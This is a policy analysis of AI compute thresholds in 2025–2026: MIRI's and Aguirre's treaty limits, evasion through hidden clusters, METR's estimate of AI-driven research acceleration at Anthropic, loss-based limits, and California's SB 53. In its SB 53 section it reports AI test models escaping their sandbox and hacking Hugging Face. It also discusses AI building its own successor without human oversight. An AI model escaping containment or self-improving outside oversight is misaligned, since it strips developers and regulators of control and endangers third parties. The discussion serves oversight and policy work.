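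The 10^25 ban is the least supported entry. In their section on thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap also co-wrote that paper, so he may know that they meant the number as a ceiling, but they don't argue for a ceiling in that section.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's lower tier as licensing, but only its rule for clusters resembles a licence. Clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing, whereas a developer would have to register a training run above 10^25 FLOP and report its compute. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the old US threshold for clusters, but it caps how fast an AI system may run, while the US threshold set how much hardware someone could own without reporting it.

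The figures for Scher and colleagues match their treaty text. Their 10^22 tier also covers further training of existing models, because the treaty counts fine-tuning as a training run.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

Under the example treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

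MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning. It begins by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take, or even training an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't settle the question because they predict loss, which is hard to translate into abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but it might be too late by the time anyone can test a model.

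MIRI therefore based its limit on existing models. It believed that even the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but that they might be close. Companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of AI speeding up research inside the companies. MIRI chose a limit well below the leading models and slightly below strong open models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 training operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Training at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

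Part of that margin allows for algorithmic progress before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening in one to two years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 operations would then produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 in 2025. So a limit set below DeepSeek-R1's training compute would probably allow a new model of about the same strength by the time the limit applied. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a two-year delay would allow the equivalent of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the middle estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

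The treaty would ban research into better training methods to limit progress after signature. Scher and colleagues call the ban unfortunate but necessary, since otherwise the compute limit would have to fall every year. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The monitored tier is partly a check on the ban, because inspectors could test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 operations to see whether methods were improving anyway.

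MIRI compares the world's position to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. This analogy supports a limit below the frontier, but it supports 10^23 as well as it supports 10^24. Braking a car also does very little harm, while a ban could deprive people of decades of better medicine and science. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would waste a great deal of value. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies it. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 could accept all their technical reasoning and still reject the limit.

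The monitored tier doesn't start lower mainly because of the burden that would place on ordinary users. MIRI wanted 10^22 operations to be high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. They probably wouldn't, since a run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. But renting those chips for the week costs less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so plenty of start-ups and university laboratories would cross it deliberately. All eight small models in the European Commission's 2025 sample were above 10^22, and each would have needed permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal without an exemption, which the treaty's technical body can grant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

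### Models already above the limit

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The low limit would not outlaw these models, because the treaty would ban only new training. Anyone could keep running a model trained before the treaty, however large. A ban on using existing models would be unenforceable anyway, because many developers have published their models' weights.

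Scher and colleagues also note that arms treaties often set limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the US and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The AI treaty would be less strict in this respect because it would not require anyone to delete a model.

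The reply works for people who only use the models. Developers who want to improve them would face a separate limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, meaning any training after a model's first large run. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 took about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 20% of the model's total and eight times the limit, so a developer could not repeat it on an old model. The small but effective step in Tülu 405B's training took 5 × 10^20 operations, few enough that it would not require permission.

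As drafted, the limit applies to each post-training run, and the definition doesn't specify whether compute from successive runs is added together. A developer could try to improve an old model through many runs just under 10^22 operations without having to report any of them. The final treaty would need a cumulative count to prevent this.

### Sixteen chips and hidden clusters

A training ban also needs a hardware rule, because a government can't inspect a cluster it doesn't know about. The treaty would require owners to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or worked together on a job. A separate cap on memory is meant to make it harder to split a training run across many small groups.

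Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, they would need this long to reach the banned level:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

MIRI's own estimate is two years, because MIRI assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Under either estimate, the largest legal unmonitored cluster could reach the 10^22 tier within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

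Someone who hid a larger cluster could go much faster. The times below assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for clusters whose owners make no special effort to hide them.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | fits in a 12-metre container |
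| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years | cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | hard to hide |

A ban at 10^27 would be much easier to enforce than one at 10^24, because breaking it within a year would take a cluster of around 100,000 chips rather than a container of 100. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, detection would fail before other parts of an agreement. They estimate that something like a million AI chips can't be traced to an owner, and that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if the owner hides them.

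MIRI knew that a higher limit would be easier to enforce but gave this little weight. It concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose that size as a compromise, since a smaller one would be safer but even harder to police, and they suggest that the limit may have to be lowered to eight H100s.

MIRI was right not to base the training limit on ease of enforcement. If a model trained with 10^24 operations is dangerous, a limit of 10^27 is easy to enforce only because it permits that model. If danger starts at 10^27, a limit of 10^24 gives inspectors time, because a violator with 100 chips could exceed it within a year but would need centuries to train a dangerous model. That protection depends on the research ban, because if training became three times as efficient each year, 100 hidden chips would do the work of 900 after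 two years.

### Aguirre's limit of 10^27

Aguirre explains in one footnote that he set his training limit at 10^27 operations because, as of March 2025, no one had used that much to train a model. He accepted that a larger or smaller number might later prove justified. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since October 2023, starting from the middle estimate for GPT-4, they would have reached about 1.4 × 10^26 operations by March 2025. At that rate, they would have taken another 17 months to reach his limit.

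In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) had earlier suggested that a lower number, 10^25 operations, might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. This was about GPT-4's level and, on some very rough estimates, about as many operations as a human brain performs in 30 years. By 2025 he was using 10^25 only as a reporting threshold. Developers had released several models above it by then, which was a fair reason to reconsider, but his footnote justifies the new limit by the size of existing models, not by what they could do.

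The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly for people to stay in control, but it looks too high to do that. The 2023 essay estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text at human speed, so the limit would let such a model run at least 10,000 times faster than a person. The number may follow from the training limit of 10^27 FLOP, which a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach in about four months. Aguirre's reporting thresholds of 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP have the same ratio. He points out the connection for the reporting thresholds but doesn't give it as a reason for the limits.

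### Why the bans differ a thousandfold

In 2025, Aguirre and MIRI were looking at much the same models, and both wrote that nobody knew at what scale models become dangerous. Aguirre proposed a limit a little above the largest existing training runs, while MIRI started from an earlier scale at which models seemed safe and lowered it to allow for better algorithms. More precise data on existing models would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how much risk to accept from models that nobody has trained.

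Aguirre and MIRI also want the limit to prevent different systems. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent human-level AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is "quite low". He would control such systems through licensing and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless, and would keep the compute limit as a backstop against superintelligence. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, because superintelligence might follow within months or a few years. Its limit has to be lower because it has to prevent an earlier, less capable system.

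A small part of the gap comes from differences in which compute is counted. Aguirre would include the compute used to prepare data and, for a distilled model, to train its teacher. The European Commission's rules leave out the teacher's training, so a distilled model could have a much lower total under them.

Miotti and colleagues also chose 10^27, but with a running limit ten times lower than Aguirre's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Miotti co-wrote, had a cap as its main provision, and his co-author asked for follow-up work to describe the limits in more detail. A fixed cap could not provide the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. If efficiency tripled every year for that long, one H100 could do the equivalent of today's 10^27 operations in about 12 minutes. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a cap meant to last for decades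 has to fall over time or come with limits on research. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap, and the head of MIRI's proposed technical body could change its thresholds with immediate effect for 30 days.

No government has adopted any of these limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, though MIRI's *Summary* still promoted it in May 2026. The choice of number would have made a large practical difference. Aguirre's training limit is at least ten times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, while MIRI's would have banned any of them trained with more than 10^24 operations.

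## Limits on how fast AI speeds up AI research

MIRI wanted its treaty to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research. Several developers address the same danger in their frameworks by naming a rate of progress, or a level of help from AI, that requires stronger safeguards.

The concern is that an AI system could design and train its successor with little human oversight, and that the successor could then do the same faster. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

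Complete automation of AI research would be a poor warning sign, because research could speed up greatly before people stopped contributing to it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. Faster progress matters even while people are still in charge, because it leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

### Doubling, tripling and a fifth of the time

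The developers chose different multiples and applied them to different things:

| Framework | Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | AI could significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | none given |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI substantially accelerates AI progress | "historical rates" |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | effective compute grows as much in one year as it used to in two | average for early 2018 to early 2024 |
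| OpenAI, April 2025 ("high") | as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("critical") | a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | overall progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

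None of the three companies seems to have published a reason for its exact multiple. Anthropic may have chosen two because "two years of progress in one" is easy to understand. OpenAI's baseline was just the last full year before it wrote the framework, though a baseline does need to come from before AI was much help. Otherwise the company would be comparing one accelerated period with another.

Google DeepMind's tripling and Anthropic's doubling are closer than they look. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold, the rate *Algorithmic progress in language models* found. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would then make effective compute grow 1.9 times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude a year. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, effective compute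 would grow 2.1 times as fast. OpenAI's "critical" level requires far more acceleration than either.

How much growth a doubling in the pace of progress represents depends on the earlier pace. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant fitting two years of growth into one, for an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. If the earlier rate was tenfold a year, the same doubling means only a 100-fold increase.

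### Measuring the speed-up from inside

Anthropic first surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and cited the survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

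In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times the code still implies more than twice the output per researcher if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

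Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much help researchers would need to double that pace. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the total would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times as much because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

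That estimate depends on labour's assumed share of research output. If the share were 70% instead of half, a threefold gain would take about five times as much labour, not nine. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, which fits her estimate. However, METR's criticism of the survey is a reason not to rely much on self-reports. If she is even roughly right, Anthropic's doubling threshold is a late warning, since researchers would be working several times faster by the time a company crossed it.

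In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. Anthropic was even less sure in the unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor of just under two, and that it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

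### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

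The results appeared on 5 November. The main finding, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

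| How METR measured the change since October 2025 | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| all developers' models | 1.4 |

The main estimate is just below the threshold, but its margin of error extends well above the threshold. Based on the index alone, the chance that Anthropic's progress had really doubled is close to 50%. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

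The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report. An outsider who can test only released models would therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

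Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's narrower finding was that progress had roughly doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed their early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

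The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and stressed how uncertain this was. Other factors probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it only about 1.7 times as fast. A rule that required AI to cause the whole doubling would not yet apply. Anthropic's rule, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that the doubling be "plausibly attributable" to AI, which is much easier to satisfy.

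METR's baseline doesn't quite match Anthropic's either. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI tools were already helping researchers. METR's estimate is too low for the policy's purpose if those tools had already sped up progress, and too high if progress was faster at some earlier time.

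Outsiders can't resolve these questions from the published report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing research methods could worsen the problem the threshold addresses, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

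Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. As of early December, it does not seem to have declared that it had met the threshold or to have paused training. Its policy no longer promises a pause unconditionally, and its next regular risk report should come by February 2027. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on the industry to slow down in September.

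### A shared limit on loss

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's own loss figures would help its competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

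Loss has one clear advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because an algorithm that produces a stronger raw model from the same number of operations also lowers the loss.

OpenAI reports its loss as "log-perplexity" on text from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. The last column converts them into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens.

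| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. Developers who chose a limit would therefore get very different delays depending on which trend continued.

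Loss doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

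Kaplan's reply on 4 December focused on this weakness. He shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he argued that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the delay to find better training methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also pointed out that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

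A capability index would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but it has the problems METR ran into at Anthropic. The score depends on which benchmarks and models go into it, and developers can tune their models to the tests. A company also can't know a model's score until it has trained the model, whereas it can monitor loss during pretraining and stop the run.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could get around a limit on loss. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would accumulate better algorithms during a pause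 and catch up very quickly when it ended, or that someone would steal the algorithms in the meantime. They still support a limit on loss, because a temporary delay is useful and developers could improve the rule later.

Nobody seems to have proposed a specific limit. The range 0.68 to 0.70 is OpenAI's forecast of when new abilities will appear, and Pachocki did not offer it as a limit. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version in which developers would not go below current loss levels for a few months, which avoids having to justify a number. Developers would also have to agree on a referee, whom Pachocki did not name, and on a common set of test text, since a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's code would be meaningless for Claude. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble the test text fairly easily.

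## The 2026 dispute over lowering the US line to 10^25

A shared limit on loss would bind only the companies that agreed to it, whereas the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are mandatory. But those laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2026, a series of break-ins by AI agents led people to ask what the laws did not cover.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, and OpenAI revealed the hack voluntarily.

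### Why SB 53 did not apply

California's position was that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state doesn't seem to have published which part of the definition the incident failed to meet, but the law's text narrows it down. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which must involve a model above 10^26 operations and take one of four forms:

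- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. For SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

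The hack seems to have injured no one, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. That rules out the first three forms, however much compute the models used. The last form is easier to argue for, because it requires no injury and the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But a model can break out of a sandbox without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to conclude that the hack made a catastrophe materially more likely.

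The compute test may not have been met either. OpenAI doesn't publish training totals, and a model still in training may not have reached 10^26 operations. Judging from the law's wording, the harm test is the more likely obstacle. If so, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made OpenAI report the hack.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it. Wiener has a point about the harm test. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But SB 1047 also started at 10^26 operations and added the $100 million cost test, so it would not have covered smaller models any better.

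### What OpenAI and California proposed

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require monitoring them for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident as narrow, covering conduct by a model that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition doesn't require actual harm, so it fits the July hack well. It would not obviously cover a model that escaped and copied itself to rented servers without exposing anyone's confidential information.

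None of the amendments Constantin reports would change the compute threshold, which suggests that OpenAI also saw the harm test and the stage of development as the gaps. This is weak evidence, however, because OpenAI had little reason to propose regulating more of its own models.

Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations came out on 18 November and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include mandatory standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown orders. They would also give the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which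 an AI designs its own successor.

The listed recommendations don't give a new compute threshold or a number for the cap on self-improvement. Their scope is also unclear. The state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Read literally, those standards would apply regardless of compute, even to a three-person company with a small chatbot. But the announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", so the drafters probably had a narrower group in mind. Someone would then have to define "powerful", and California law already sets that definition at 10^26.

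### Anthropic's lower line

Anthropic had been advocating a lower number since June, in a proposal called the Advanced AI Framework. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, the proposal would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and meet the financial test of $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Huxiu counts five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

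The compute figure matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but better algorithms have already more than offset that reduction. If training efficiency triples every year, 10^25 operations in October 2026 can train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 when President Biden signed his order in October 2023. A threshold set at the capability that 10^26 operations could achieve then would now be about 4 × 10^24. This supports a lower line only if one thinks models that capable still need watching. The officials behind the 2023 order wanted notice of models beyond the frontier, and these models no longer qualify.

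On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). By these accounts, the bill should use the framework's conditions for coverage. Huxiu assumed that it did, but wrote before it had the bill's full text.

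The draft also reuses California's definition of a catastrophe, this time to limit when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Cimino confirmed that the figures came directly from California law.

SB 53 uses those figures to define which risks a developer should plan for, and a high threshold there mostly reduces paperwork. The draft bill would use them to determine when the government may stop a release, so setting them too high could leave a dangerous model in use. Huxiu notes that no publicly known AI accident has been large enough to meet them. The test concerns imminent risk rather than past harm, which weakens this criticism, but the Hugging Face hack would very likely have fallen short, and Mowshowitz cites it as an example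 of why the thresholds are too high. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, criticized the compute figure the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the figure was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He thought smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that large laboratories could easily absorb.

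On compute alone, he is right that start-ups could cross the line. Training with 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million, and the price keeps falling. But the framework's financial conditions exempt nearly all of the companies he mentions. The examples below are invented, and the last column uses the conditions Huxiu reports:

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Main duties under SB 53? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
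|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up renting its chips | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | no | no |
| Fast-growing maker of coding tools | 2 × 10^25 | $1 billion | $400 million | no | yes |
| Laboratory with no customers | 7 × 10^26 | none | $1.5 billion | no | yes |
| Large developer that trains efficiently | 7 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $5 billion | no | yes |

The second row resembles Cursor, which announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Its Composer models are based on Kimi K2.5, which started from a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, which implies that it used at least 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor would probably meet both conditions, so Huxiu's count of five looks low.

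That partly supports the word "eventually". A company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in just over two years, and by then 10^25 operations will be even cheaper. But a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to comply. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that checking one model at 10^25 under stricter European rules would cost about €1 million, roughly 0.2% of that revenue. Independent developers are far from meeting either financial condition.

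Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a two-tier bill. If Congress copied SB 53's lighter tier, which has no revenue test, and set the threshold at 10^25, the law would cover a start-up that spent $14 million on one training run. Sacks would then be right about which companies the law covered, though their duties would be light.

With the financial conditions in place, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 does little to separate start-ups from large laboratories. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for 10^25 operations with 1.4% of that budget. The choice mainly determines whether a rich developer can avoid the law's requirements by training efficiently.

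Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would prefer to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than an approval regime. Liability needs no compute threshold, because a court would look at who caused the harm. But it takes effect after the harm, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

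### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's disclosure on 4 December undercut the comparison with leading models that Sacks had made four days earlier. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. For those models, 10^25 is at most ten times lower, not 100 times. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), quotes a sentence adding that "in many cases they used considerably less".

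Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This matters because SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. If Kaplan had been describing only pretraining, many of the models might still have been above the line.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A reply by Vladimir Nesov in the LessWrong discussion gives an idea of how far off they could be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each of them. After the disclosure he lowered this to perhaps 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

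- before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10^26
- after: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The estimate fell by a factor of four, to below the legal threshold. Nesov adjusted his assumptions to fit what Anthropic had said, so the new figure doesn't independently confirm it. Both sets of assumptions had seemed compatible with Anthropic's prices and hardware, so outsiders had no reliable way to tell whether SB 53 covered these models. Estimates for other secretive developers rest on similar reasoning. An error of this size can easily reverse a judgement about whether a model is above 10^26, but it would barely affect a judgement that a model is above 10^25.

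The consequences for state law depend on whether a duty applies to the company or the model. In California, a single model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than that. If so, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't have to give the state a risk assessment when it releases a Claude model below 10^26. Nor would it have to report a critical safety incident involving that model, even if people died. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws, like California's, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Much of this doesn't apply to a model below 10^26, and South Korea's decree has the same gap.

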